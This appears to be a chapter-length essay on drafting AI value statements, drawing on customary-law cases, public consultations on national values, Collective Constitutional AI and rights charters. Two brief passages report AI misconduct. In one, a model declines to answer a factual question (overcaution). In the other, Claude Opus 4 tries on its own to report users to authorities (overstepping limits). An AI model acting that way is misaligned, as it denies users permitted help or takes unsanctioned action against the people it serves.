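Nwamitwa won in the lower courts, which relied on past practice, but the Constitutional Court reversed their decisions. It held that past practice is enough to prove a customary rule unless the community itself appears to have changed the rule. Here the royal family and the traditional authority spoke for the community, and their resolutions were the main evidence of change. Some members objected, but the court accepted the change because these bodies had the power to make it. The ruling protects a community's right to reform itself, but it leaves the reform to those who already hold office.

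In *Mayelane v Ngwenyama* (2013), two women each said they had married Hlengani Moyana, who died in 2009. Modjadji Mayelane, the first wife, argued that the second marriage was invalid under Xitsonga custom because she had not consented to it. The judges didn't think the parties had told them enough about the custom, so they asked for more evidence and received statements from people in polygynous marriages, traditional leaders and academic experts.

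Some witnesses said that a first wife had to consent to her husband's second marriage, and others said that he only had to tell her. Without counting the witnesses on each side, the majority found enough agreement to conclude that the husband had to tell her. Moyana had not done so, so his second marriage was invalid. The majority then developed the custom to require the first wife's consent in future marriages, because the constitution protects women's equality and dignity. The judges who wrote separately thought the original evidence already showed that consent was necessary. The majority's approach is still the better model for a drafter, because readers can see which part of the rule came from the community and which part the judges added.

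Namibia asks communities to write down their own customary law. An act of 2000 requires each traditional authority to ascertain its community's customary law after consulting the members. Researchers at the University of Namibia, led by Manfred Hinz, helped communities prepare what they called self-statements, and began publishing them in 2010 under the title *Customary Law Ascertained*. Each community chose what to include, and the oral law remained in force alongside the text. Communities could record reforms as well as traditions. Leaders in the north, for example, agreed in 1993 that a widow could stay on her late husband's land, and communities there later added that rule to their written laws. People settle their disagreements before they write the text, though, so a reader can't tell whose views were rejected.

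New Zealand's Supreme Court sought an expert statement of tikanga, or Māori customary law, in *Ellis v R* (2022). Peter Ellis, who was not Māori, had been convicted in 1993 of sexually abusing children at a Christchurch nursery. He died in 2019, before his appeal was heard, and the court had to decide whether the appeal should continue. The judges asked both sides to address tikanga, and the lawyers arranged a wānanga, a meeting for discussion and learning, with several experts. Two of them, Hirini Moko Mead and Pou Temara, wrote a statement, which the court attached to its judgment. They explained that a person's mana, or standing, survives death, and that a dispute needs a resolution that restores balance. The complainants had mana too, so tikanga did not simply favour Ellis.

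The judges voted three to two to let the appeal continue, and in a separate judgment they quashed the convictions. All five accepted that tikanga can help shape the common law. The majority also abandoned colonial tests that a custom once had to pass before a court would recognise it. The experts' statement is a good source for a drafter because it has named authors and explains how the concepts relate to each other. But both sides accepted it, so the case did not test what a court should do when experts disagree, or when tribes follow different versions of tikanga.

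### The Natal Code

Colonial officials also wrote custom down, and in Natal, now part of South Africa, their work lasted for more than a century. An 1875 law set up a board to codify the law of the colony's African population, and in 1878 the board published a code as a guide for magistrates. In 1891 the colony enacted a revised version as binding law. The code treated women as minors for life, under the guardianship of a male relative, and gave the head of a homestead control over its property. Later governments revised the code but kept these ideas for generations.

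Elizabeth Gumede married under customary law in 1968. She brought up four children and ran the household, and her husband refused to let her take a job. He later sought a divorce, and under the codes then in force he owned all the family's property. In *Gumede v President of the Republic of South Africa* (2008), the Constitutional Court struck those provisions down. Dikgang Moseneke, the deputy chief justice, wrote that customary law had been allowed to degenerate into a "vitrified set of norms". Scholars have argued that in earlier practice a family head held property for the family's benefit, with duties to each wife's household. The codes turned that responsibility into something much closer to private ownership.

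The people officials consulted also stood to gain from how they described custom. In *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985), the historian Martin Chanock studied colonial Malawi and Zambia, where young men were earning wages and women could more easily leave their villages. Chiefs and older men were losing control over both groups. They told the British that custom gave them this control, and colonial courts enforced their account as ancient tradition. Officials would probably have written a different law if they had asked the young women.

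But unwritten custom also favours insiders. A widow who has to ask her husband's relatives what the custom is will hear their version, and they may want her land. The written rule in northern Namibia gave widows a text to show the relatives. Elders can adapt an unwritten rule as easily to help a friend as to handle a hard case. The history of the Natal Code is some reason not to write custom down, but it is a stronger reason to consult the people a rule burdens, record where they disagree and keep the text open to revision.

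### Inferring values from behaviour

If everyone consulted has a stake in the answer, an AI system could watch what people do instead of asking them. In inverse reinforcement learning, software observes behaviour and works out which goals would explain it. People don't always choose the best way to get what they want, so the software also has to work out how they go wrong.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They described a person with a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions. The result is a policy π, the complete set of things the person would do in every situation:

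p(R) = π

An observer sees at most the policy π, which describes how people behave. For any reward, there is a planner that turns it into exactly that policy, so even perfect knowledge of the behaviour cannot rule out any reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't help to work out what people want from how they behave. One simple explanation is that people want exactly what they do and plan perfectly. Another is that they want the opposite and always make the worst possible choice. A third is that they want nothing and merely behave as they do. Each requires little more than a description of the behaviour. The true explanation, which includes people's actual desires and failings, is probably more complicated.

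The invented benefits office shows why this matters. Suppose that 20 per cent of the people it refuses go on to appeal. The formula that preference models use can be extended to describe their choice:

P(appeal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wv + b)))

Here v is how much better off claimants think they would be if they appealed, w is how strongly that belief affects their decision, and b is the effect of anything else, such as dread of the forms. In all four explanations below, wv + b equals −1.4, so the probability of appealing is about 20 per cent.

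| What might be true of claimants | v | w | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would rather let the matter drop, and do | −1.4 | 1 | 0 |
| They want to appeal but dread the process | +2.0 | 1 | −3.4 |
| They have no preference and usually do nothing | 0 | 1 | −1.4 |
| They want to appeal but choose against their own wishes | +1.4 | −1 | 0 |

The last explanation is absurd, but it fits the figures. The first two are both plausible, and they support opposite policies. More figures of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. If the official's discouraging notice cut appeals to 10 per cent, wv + b would fall by about 0.8. The notice might have lowered v by teaching claimants something useful about their chances, as the official would prefer to think, or lowered b by frightening them, as an advice charity would prefer to think.

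Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the observer has to add normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and researchers have since found several sources for them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues trained neural networks to learn people's biases from behaviour. Their method needed either some tasks with known goals or an assumption that people choose nearly optimally, and the results improved only modestly. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that behaviour in sufficiently different environments can reveal a reward almost completely, but only if the observer already knows how the person turns wants into choices, which is the part Armstrong and Mindermann said was missing.

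People also talk about what they do. A claimant might say that she wanted to appeal but gave up when she saw the form. Most listeners would take that as evidence for the second row of the table. But her words are also behaviour, and interpreting them requires assuming that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is reasonable, and far easier to defend than a formula for human irrationality. The theorem doesn't rule out learning values from evidence, but someone has to choose the assumptions, and a drafter can at least write hers down. Developers who train on human ratings also choose an assumption when they treat a rater's selection of an answer as a slightly noisy sign that the answer is better.

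### Models as predictors of local norms

Language models have been trained on an enormous amount of such talk, and they can predict many everyday norms well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Pontus Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 how appropriate Americans would consider each of 555 combinations of behaviour and situation. It predicted the average rating more accurately than every human participant did. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are all now more than a year old, each beat at least 96 per cent of participants.

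A drafter could therefore ask a model for a first list of a country's norms, and it would probably give a better one than any single official would. But the models in the study tended to make the same mistakes, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. An average also hides minorities who disagree with it.

The subjects were Americans, and the models' training data included a great deal about them. In *NormAd* (2025), Abhinav Rao and colleagues tested earlier models on stories about etiquette in 75 countries, and the models did better with English-speaking cultures than with those of the global South. Models can also fail with norms missing from their training data, as they did in Wynn and colleagues' simulated community. Customary law is similarly difficult where people pass it on orally, and for some communities a colonial code may be most of what the training data contains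 about their law.

In the invented benefits office, a model might predict that most people would find the discouraging notice unfair. The drafter could check that by asking the public, but she wouldn't learn whether officials already have a rule against such letters. She can use Jennings's questions to find that out. The office has never sent such a letter, which proves little if nobody ever thought of it. But suppose a retired official remembers that a manager proposed a similar letter years ago, and that colleagues refused because an office shouldn't talk people out of challenging its own mistakes. That is one precedent in which people felt bound and had a good reason, and Jennings thought one might be enough. The drafter should still look for someone who remembers it differently, and ask the advisers who help claimants whether the office's letters have always been as fair as its staff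 believe.

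## Asking the public to state its values

Judges, officials and elders can tell a drafter what a society values, but they are a small part of it, so she could also ask everyone else. Several governments have asked their citizens to help write down the nation's values or rights, and most of these efforts ended with no text. AI researchers have tried the same thing on a smaller scale since 2023 and have produced lists, though no public body had asked them to.

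### Britain's statement of values

In July 2007, days after Gordon Brown became prime minister, his government proposed to work with the public on a British statement of values. The proposal was part of *The Governance of Britain* (2007), a green paper (a document that sets out plans for consultation). In the foreword, Brown and his justice secretary, Jack Straw, called their plans the first step in a national conversation. That September, Brown announced that a Citizens' Summit would formulate the statement, according to the research note *Citizens' Juries*.

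Many writers doubted that it could be done. In Prospect's *In search of British values 2* (2007), the journalist Ian Jack said that values are hard to define, and that even George Orwell had been happier describing national characteristics. His piece was part of a survey of fifty writers and intellectuals. Weir's *In search of Britishness* called the green paper "intrinsically un-British" and agreed with the political scientist David Beetham that it was prescriptive. *Failing Politics?*, a formal response to the government, objected that nobody can "rediscover" fixed British values unless such values once held the country together. It also pointed out that many people in the United Kingdom did not think of Britain as their nation.

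Thompson mentions in *Opening Statements* that the government was still planning the summit in 2008. In the end it instead hired a research company to run a series of day-long discussions, which Campbell-Hall, Coulter and colleagues (2010) describe in *People and power*. In the autumn of 2009, 457 people met in London, Cardiff, Sheffield, Gateshead and Edinburgh. The researchers had recruited them to reflect the population's mix of ages, classes, religions and ethnic groups. Participants watched speakers argue for and against each proposal, talked in groups of about ten, and voted several times during the day. Of the original participants, 225 came to a second round and 110 to a final meeting in February 2010.

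Two in three participants agreed that the British had shared values, and one in five disagreed. Support for a written statement rose from just over six in ten at the first events to just over seven in ten at the last. The totals changed little even though nearly half of the participants changed their minds during the first discussions. In Edinburgh, unlike elsewhere, people liked the idea of a written statement less the longer they talked about it.

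At the final meeting, participants discussed a list of eleven values, including freedom of expression, equality of opportunity, fair play, justice and tolerance. They decided that three of them (resilience, politeness and compassion) were personal qualities and did not bind a country together. They mostly agreed on what the other words meant, but not on what the values required in practice. Tolerance, for example, seemed good to them until they considered how much to tolerate.

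No government adopted a statement, more likely because the government ran out of time than because the public opposed reform. Ministers had promised to go ahead only if the public wanted reform, and the votes suggest that it did. But the research came out on 30 March 2010, five weeks before a general election that removed Labour from office, and the coalition that replaced it did not continue the project. After nearly three years, the Labour government still had no draft. Participants had asked to see one before going further, and a Swiss team later took that approach when it consulted residents about principles for an AI model.

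Britain got an official list anyway in 2011, when the coalition government's counter-extremism strategy named "fundamental British values": democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and mutual respect and tolerance of different faiths and beliefs. Schools in England have had to promote them since 2014. Officials wrote the list for their own purposes, without holding discussions like those of 2009. If a model is trained on British government documents, its training data will contain this list far more often than the one the 2009 participants made.

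### Australia and Northern Ireland

Australia's government began a national consultation on human rights in December 2008. It appointed a committee under Frank Brennan, a Jesuit priest and lawyer, to find out which rights Australians wanted to protect and how. The committee held round tables across the country and received 35,014 written submissions. Of the submissions that took a position on a national human rights act, 87 per cent supported one (27,888 to 4,203). The committee also commissioned a telephone poll of 1,200 randomly chosen people, of whom 57 per cent were in favour, 14 per cent were against and the rest were neutral.

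The 30-point gap shows how much the result depends on who answers. Campaign groups had encouraged their supporters to write in, and people who are neutral about a human rights act seldom make submissions. Both figures showed support for an act, and the committee recommended one. In April 2010 the government decided not to introduce it, because it thought an act would divide the country.

In Northern Ireland, work on a bill of rights stalled because the political parties disagreed. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which ended most of the violence, called for advice on rights that would reflect the region's circumstances. A new human rights commission delivered that advice ten years later. Nationalist parties generally wanted a long list that included social and economic rights, while unionist parties wanted a short one. British ministers took up few of the proposals and later said that they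 could not go ahead without agreement among the parties. When a committee of the Northern Ireland Assembly reported on the subject in 2022, the Democratic Unionist Party still did not support a bill of rights. The organisers of the British discussions had avoided Northern Ireland because they feared confusing people about its separate process.

In each case, a government began the process and kept the power to ignore the result. Citizens in Britain and Australia gave fairly clear answers, and in Northern Ireland campaigners' polls found wide support in both communities, so public disagreement about values does not explain why these projects ended without a text. A developer could easily finish such a list because no election or rival party could stop it, but that advantage is worrying.

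### A survey in Sri Lanka

In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) set out to train models on the values of Sri Lanka, which has no single official statement of them. They wrote a survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 candidate values. Most came from international questionnaires such as the World Values Survey, and they added 15 more after asking several chatbots what Sri Lankans care about. They put the survey online for thirty days, received 205 usable responses, and kept the 40 values that more than half of respondents endorsed.

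Respect for elders came top with 97 per cent, and politeness had 96. Equality and justice only just passed, with 52.5 and 52.7 per cent. To see how secure those places are, one can calculate the sampling error, the amount by which a random sample is likely to differ from the population by chance. For a share *p* among *n* answers, the usual 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For equality, *p* is 0.525 and *n* is 202, which gives a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points. If the respondents were a random sample, support among all Sri Lankans could plausibly be from 46 to 59 per cent. Seven of the 51 values are so close to the cutoff that chance alone could have determined whether they stayed on the list.

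| Value | Endorsed by (%) | Answers | 95% range (%) | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belonging | 55.9 | 202 | 49.1–62.8 | Yes |
| Spirituality | 55.6 | 201 | 48.7–62.4 | Yes |
| Justice | 52.7 | 194 | 45.6–59.7 | Yes |
| Equality | 52.5 | 202 | 45.6–59.4 | Yes |
| Community | 46.9 | 201 | 40.0–53.8 | No |
| Wealth | 46.0 | 189 | 38.9–53.1 | No |
| Social standing | 44.5 | 191 | 37.5–51.5 | No |

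These ranges assume that each value was measured by a single question, although the researchers averaged several questions for some values. Muthugala and colleagues published narrower margins of about 5 points because they used an 85 per cent confidence level. Even with those margins, the ranges for equality and justice cross the line.

The uncertainty is larger than this, because the formula assumes that everyone in the country was equally likely to answer. The respondents were people who were online, heard about the survey and chose to take part. Suppose that only 45 per cent of Sri Lankans endorse equality, but that those who do are 1.35 times as likely as others to fill in a survey about values. Then 52.5 per cent of respondents would endorse it, the figure the researchers found. A larger sample would shrink the margin of error but would not bring the estimate closer to 45 per cent. Only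 three respondents were Burghers, a small community descended partly from European settlers, so the survey provides almost no information about their views.

The survey's wording also caused problems. Only 11 per cent of respondents endorsed democracy and 8 per cent endorsed opposition to corruption, so the researchers dropped both values. Yet in 2022 huge crowds of Sri Lankans had driven a president from office, with corruption among their main complaints. The researchers noticed in a pilot that many people rated "political freedom" as unimportant when asked about it by name, but supported it when they read about a situation that involved it. They sensibly warn against taking the low figures as a measure of how much these values matter to Sri Lankans, but that is also a reason not to use the figures to decide which values to list.

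To turn the list into training data, the researchers had GPT-5-Mini match 46,717 Sri Lankan news stories to values and write short scenarios from them, each with an explanation of how the situation supported a Sri Lankan value. Their keyword list still included peace, wealth and political freedom, which fewer than half of the respondents had endorsed. They then trained three small open models on about 120,000 of these examples in each language, along with general instructions in Sinhala, and tested them on 1,000 questions. For each question, the models had to decide whether one, both or neither of two statements was justifiable.

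| Model | Accuracy before (%) | After (%) | In Sinhala before (%) | In Sinhala after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all parameters trained | 61.0 | 86.3 | 49.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small added set trained | 64.5 | 73.6 | 56.3 | 73.5 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, a small added set trained | 73.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 40.8 |

Both Qwen models improved and Aya-Expanse got much worse, perhaps because the training settings did not suit it. Some of the improvement had little to do with values, since the smaller Qwen model answered in the wrong format 18 per cent of the time before training and never afterwards. Gemma-4-31B, a larger model with none of this training, scored highest, at 95.3 per cent. One question is about how to deal peacefully with a colleague who spreads false rumours, and the choice is between spreading a rumour in return and having a quiet word. Answering it correctly requires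 no knowledge of Sri Lanka. The test is better evidence that a model can reason about everyday morality in Sinhala than that it has learned what distinguishes Sri Lankan values from others.

### Collective Constitutional AI

A survey like this lets people rate values that someone else has chosen. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which the public wrote the statements as well as rating them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region, what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could take part, because in the pilots other people gave too many unusable answers.

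The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. They had to vote on thirty statements before adding any, which cut down on repetition and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, insults and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

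To choose among these, they wanted statements that people of differing outlooks could accept. Software sorted the participants into groups by how they had voted, and found two, one almost twice as large as the other. The organisers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, which is the estimated probability that a random member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for every other group:

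GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group 1) × P(agree with s | group 2) × …

Because the score is the product of the shares, low support in any group lowers it. For example, 1,000 voters might fall into a group of 700 and a group of 300, and vote on two statements.

| | Group of 700 | Group of 300 | All 1,000 | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 99% agree | 70% agree | 90.3% agree | 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.693 |
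| Statement B | 86% agree | 86% agree | 86.0% agree | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.740 |

Statement A has 43 more supporters, but B has the higher score. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the list Anthropic already used for its Claude models. That put the cut-off at 0.723, so B would have been included and A left out. A statement would miss the list if less than 72.3 per cent of either group supported it, even if everyone in the other group did.

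A fixed cut-off on this measure gets stricter as the software finds more groups. A statement that 90 per cent of every group supports scores 0.81 if there are two groups, but only 0.59 if there are five. The groups are based on voting patterns and need not match religion, race or income. A minority whose members vote like everyone else on most statements will not show up as a group, so the formula will not protect it on the one statement where they differ.

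The organisers merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained a model on the result. They trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's list. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

| Measure | Public's list | Anthropic's list |
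|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings are calculated like chess ratings, from the choices of people who talked to two models at once and picked the better answer each time. The model with Anthropic's list rated higher on harmlessness, but that difference was barely statistically significant, and no other difference in the ratings was significant. The model with the public's list showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for stereotyping, including disability, age and race. It was also more willing to answer factual questions that sound controversial. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

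Its answers to political survey questions, however, were two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often refused to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial model, and a model that withholds opinions will not sound much like them, so following the public's instructions is evidently different from imitating the public.

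The experiment was the first to show that a company could train a working model on principles chosen by public vote without making it less capable. It is less clear whether the model followed those principles, because the researchers had no direct way to measure that. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles by itself.

### Reasons and shared drafts

Polis records whether people agree but not why, and the participants never discussed the statements with each other. More recent projects have tried to add either the reasons or the discussion.

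Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, worked from the reasons people wrote for their preferences. In one example, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies politely ask what that means. Raters preferred the longer one, writing that the shorter one seemed dismissive because it told the user to rephrase the question in English. Someone who saw only their choice might conclude instead that people like detail.

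The researchers' method takes raters' reasons for preferring one answer to another, and people's separate statements about how AI should behave in general. A language model rewrites these as principles, software groups the similar ones, and the language model summarises each group. The researchers kept ten principles, five from each kind of source, and compared them with ten that an older method had inferred from raters' choices alone.

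Of 51 people who saw both lists, 40 preferred the new one for governing AI in the United States. The older list was weak competition, because all its principles were about style, such as using clear paragraphs, and none mentioned honesty or harm. Surprisingly, another 50 people who rated the principles one at a time hardly distinguished between the two lists. People apparently care about what a list covers as a whole, which they cannot express when they vote on single statements, as they do in Polis. Bell and colleagues regard their list as a candidate that the people concerned would still have to discuss and ratify.

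In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. In August 2025 it reported on an exercise in which about a thousand people from many countries ranked possible answers to contentious requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI found that these mostly agreed with the Model Spec it had already written. Where they did not, OpenAI made the final decision, clarifying the Spec in some places and rejecting the public's preference in others. For example, it declined to let its models produce more tailored political content because of the danger of mass persuasion, and that may well have been the right decision.

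In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the Habermas Machine, a system to support group discussion. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that public decisions should rest on free and reasoned discussion. Small groups of people in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements the group might agree on. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined those predictions to choose one. The members then criticised the chosen draft, and the system revised it in the same way.

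More than 5,000 people took part. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups ended less divided than they began. The revised statements also reflected what dissenting members had written. The researchers got similar results with a sample chosen to represent the British population. The method would suit the participants of 2010, who thought that members of the public should draft the statement of values with a distinguished writer. But members of these groups never spoke to one another, and the system did not check whether their claims were true, so a group could agree on a statement that was well written but mistaken.

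### Words that everyone can accept

People agree most easily on statements that commit them to little. Under one principle on the American public's list, the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities". The British participants feared that any list acceptable to every culture and religion might have to be very vague. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that many of the public's principles would fail as legal drafting. Legislators also use vague words to reach agreement, but courts and agencies later settle what the words mean, and they can consult a record of the debates. The public's list came with no such record and no institution to interpret it.

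However, lists written by experts are vague too. In a study by He and colleagues, five language models judged whether answers in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. So vagueness is a reason to ask the public better questions rather than leave the drafting to the company. Huang and colleagues suggest having people judge particular cases as well as principles. The written reasons that Bell and colleagues collected could also serve as the missing record, showing later readers what people had meant by a word.

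Minorities have more cause to worry. Caputo describes the Collective Constitutional AI process as a kind of majority rule, while crediting it with producing a model that performed at least as well as Anthropic's. Huang and colleagues can reply that group-aware consensus exists to prevent a large group from outvoting a small one. It does keep principles from being imposed on a minority, but only by leaving statements out, and it does little to get the minority's own principles onto the list. A statement that matters a great deal to a small group will also fail if everyone else is indifferent, since indifferent people tend to vote "pass".

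### Who asks the question

Organisers also influence the answer before anyone votes. Ministers opened most of the British events. The Australian committee's terms of reference ruled out a bill of rights entrenched in the constitution. In the American experiment, the organisers wrote 21 statements to start people off and based a third of them on Anthropic's existing principles.

The organisers also decided which statements were relevant. One participant proposed that "The AI should report illegal activity". The organisers removed the statement because a chatbot could not report anything, so nobody voted on it. That reason was out of date within two years. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4, when it had the means, sometimes tried to report users to the authorities over what it took to be serious wrongdoing, and the company then needed an answer to the question the participant had raised.

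Huang and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They reply that the 21 opening statements were a small part of the final 275, that they edited as little as they could, and that they published the votes and their code so that others could make different choices and compare the results. The last point is the strongest, because no organiser can avoid framing a question, but outsiders with the data can check how much the framing mattered. Organisers should also publish the statements they removed, with the reason for each removal.

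Nobody had authorised Anthropic to ask Americans for a set of principles, and nobody could have made the company use them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* defends the exercise by arguing that the public needs a say in how AI behaves because AI will affect how people work and communicate on a mass scale. This is a good argument for asking, but it does not show that a thousand people can consent on behalf of everyone else, and Huang and colleagues are careful not to claim that the participants speak for the American public. A drafter can treat the answers as evidence of what people value, and good evidence if she chose the sample well, but a mandate would have to come from a body that the public can remove.

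### What the public might say about the notice

In the British discussions of 2010, participants said that justice included equal access to lawyers and courts, and not being penalised "through ignorance of system, or lack of resources or information". If the invented benefits office is in a country like Britain, this supports adding the deadline, the steps for appealing and a source of free advice to the official's notice. The court decisions had left open whether access to an appeal includes being told how to use it. The participants said that it does, although nobody had asked them about benefits.

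The same participants also worried that "undeserving" people would take advantage of their rights. Some might well consider benefit claimants undeserving and approve of a letter that discouraged appeals. A drafter can't tell from their definition of justice whether they would, so she should show people the actual letters. One version could contain only the two discouraging facts, and another could add the information about appealing. She should also ask for reasons, because someone who prefers the first letter to save public money has a different view from someone who thinks it spares claimants wasted effort.

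She also has to decide whom to ask. Suppose 40 people in a random sample of 1,000 have had a claim refused. If all 40 object to the discouraging letter and 95 per cent of the others accept it, the letter has 91 per cent support. Group-aware consensus would help only if the software put the 40 in a separate group, which is unlikely if they vote like everyone else on other questions. If the drafter defines refused claimants as a group from the start, the letter's score is zero. She would need to recruit more than 40 of them to be confident of their view, and some should be people who gave up without appealing, because the notice would affect them most.

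## Choosing how binding a charter should be

A drafter who has used evidence from courts, officials and the public to draw up a short list of values still has to decide what the model should do when an instruction conflicts with one of them. Countries that adopted a charter of rights faced a similar decision about statutes and made different choices. A Canadian court can strike down a law that breaches a listed right, whereas a New Zealand court has to apply it.

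### One kind of law under four charters

Several countries tried to make drug dealers easier to convict by passing laws that required people caught with drugs to prove part of their innocence. Courts in Canada, Britain, New Zealand and the Australian state of Victoria each had to decide what to do about one of these laws.

Canadian police found eight small vials of hashish oil and about $620 in cash on David Oakes. The law treated anyone in possession of a narcotic as a trafficker unless they proved otherwise. In *R v Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this rule breached the presumption of innocence in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Charter is part of the *Constitution Act, 1982*, which ranks above ordinary law, so the rule could no longer be enforced against anyone.

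Canadian legislatures can override some court rulings on rights. Under section 33 of the same act, Parliament or a provincial legislature can declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights, including free expression, equality and the presumption of innocence. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. Legislationline's *Constitutional Act (1982)* lists rights that section 33 cannot override, including political participation, freedom of movement and language rights. Parliament could therefore have restored the rule struck down in *Oakes*, but only by declaring that it was overriding a right.

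In Britain, the Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely in domestic courts on most of the rights in the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights. Under section 3, judges must interpret legislation compatibly with those rights "so far as it is possible to do so". In *R v Lambert* (2001), Steven Lambert had been carrying a bag of cocaine but said he had not known what was in it. Drugs legislation gave him a defence if he could "prove" this. Most of the law lords thought section 3 allowed them to read "prove" as "give some evidence", which would leave the prosecution to disprove his claim. Lambert still lost, partly because his trial had taken place before the Human Rights Act came into force.

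Some statutes are too clear for such a reading. A senior court can then make a declaration of incompatibility under section 4, but the statute stays in force. In December 2004 the House of Lords made such a declaration against a law that let ministers detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. The government kept holding suspects for nearly three months, until Parliament replaced the law.

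Parliament usually acts on these declarations. An early count in Hodder Education Magazines' *human rights and gender reassignment* found that higher courts had overturned eight of 28 declarations, and that the government had changed the law in 19 of the other 20 cases. But Parliament can refuse. A Scottish court made a declaration against the ban on convicted prisoners voting in 2007, and MPs voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban in 2011.

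The Human Rights Act binds officials more tightly than it binds Parliament. Open Rights Group's *Human Rights Act 1998* explains that a public authority acts unlawfully if it breaches a Convention right, unless a statute left it no choice. Courts can also strike down regulations that a minister could have drafted to comply with those rights, according to Liberty's *How the Human Rights Act works*.

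New Zealand's government proposed a supreme, entrenched bill of rights in 1985, but many people objected to giving judges power over Parliament. The New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990 is an ordinary statute. Section 6 requires courts to prefer a meaning consistent with the listed rights when a statute's wording allows one. Section 4 does not let them set aside a statute for breaching those rights.

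Paul Hansen's case tested both sections. The law presumed that anyone with more than a certain amount of cannabis meant to supply it "until the contrary is proved". Hansen's lawyers wanted the reading that the law lords had favoured in *Lambert*. New Zealand's Supreme Court rejected that reading in *R v Hansen* (2007) because it thought "proved" could only have its ordinary meaning. Most of the judges considered the rule an unjustified limit on the presumption of innocence, but they had to apply it, and Hansen lost.

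New Zealand's courts can also declare a statute inconsistent with the Bill of Rights Act. Since a 2022 amendment to the act, the attorney-general must notify Parliament of a declaration, and a minister must report the government's response. In November 2022 the Supreme Court declared that a voting age of 18 discriminated against younger people without justification. The government had to respond but did not have to lower the age, and a later government withdrew a bill that would have lowered it for local elections.

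Victoria's Charter of Human Rights and Responsibilities Act 2006 is similar to the British Act, but judges may only choose a reading consistent with the statute's purpose. Vera Momcilovic was convicted of trafficking after police found drugs in her flat, though her partner admitted they were his. Victorian law presumed that the drugs were hers unless she proved otherwise. Victoria's Court of Appeal applied the presumption and declared it inconsistent with the charter. In 2011 the High Court of Australia set the declaration aside and quashed her conviction, because it found that on an ordinary reading the presumption did not apply to trafficking. Most of its judges also declined to read the charter as giving courts the power over wording that British judges have under section 3.

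| Charter | What a court can do about a conflicting statute | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Strike it down | The court, unless a legislature uses section 33 |
| Britain | Reinterpret it, even against its natural meaning, or declare it incompatible | Parliament |
| New Zealand | Choose a consistent meaning if the words allow one, or declare it inconsistent | Parliament |
| Victoria | Choose a consistent meaning that fits its purpose, or declare it inconsistent | The state parliament, after a minister responds within six months |

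Britain and New Zealand have similarly worded rules of interpretation, but their judges have read them very differently. The strength of a presumption therefore depends on the people who apply it as well as on the text. A drafter who writes "interpret instructions consistently with this value where possible" will need to include examples of what counts as possible.

### Britain and Australia in late 2026

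British politicians are now arguing over whether to keep the charter they have, the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). According to PoliticsHome's *Tory MPs Told To Sign Pledge Supporting Leaving The ECHR* (2026), Conservative MPs were asked in November to confirm that they support leaving. Reform UK, a party further to the right, had already promised something similar, as Jones (2026) complains in *The Conservatives have followed Reform UK*. Leaving the treaty and repealing the Human Rights Act are separate steps, though a government that took one would probably take the other. In *The European Convention on Human Rights*, the law reform charity JUSTICE argues that doing both would threaten the Good Friday Agreement and force officials to rework hundreds of statutes and policies. YouGov's *What do Britons really think about leaving the ECHR?* describes a poll in which 46 per cent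 opposed leaving and 29 per cent supported it.

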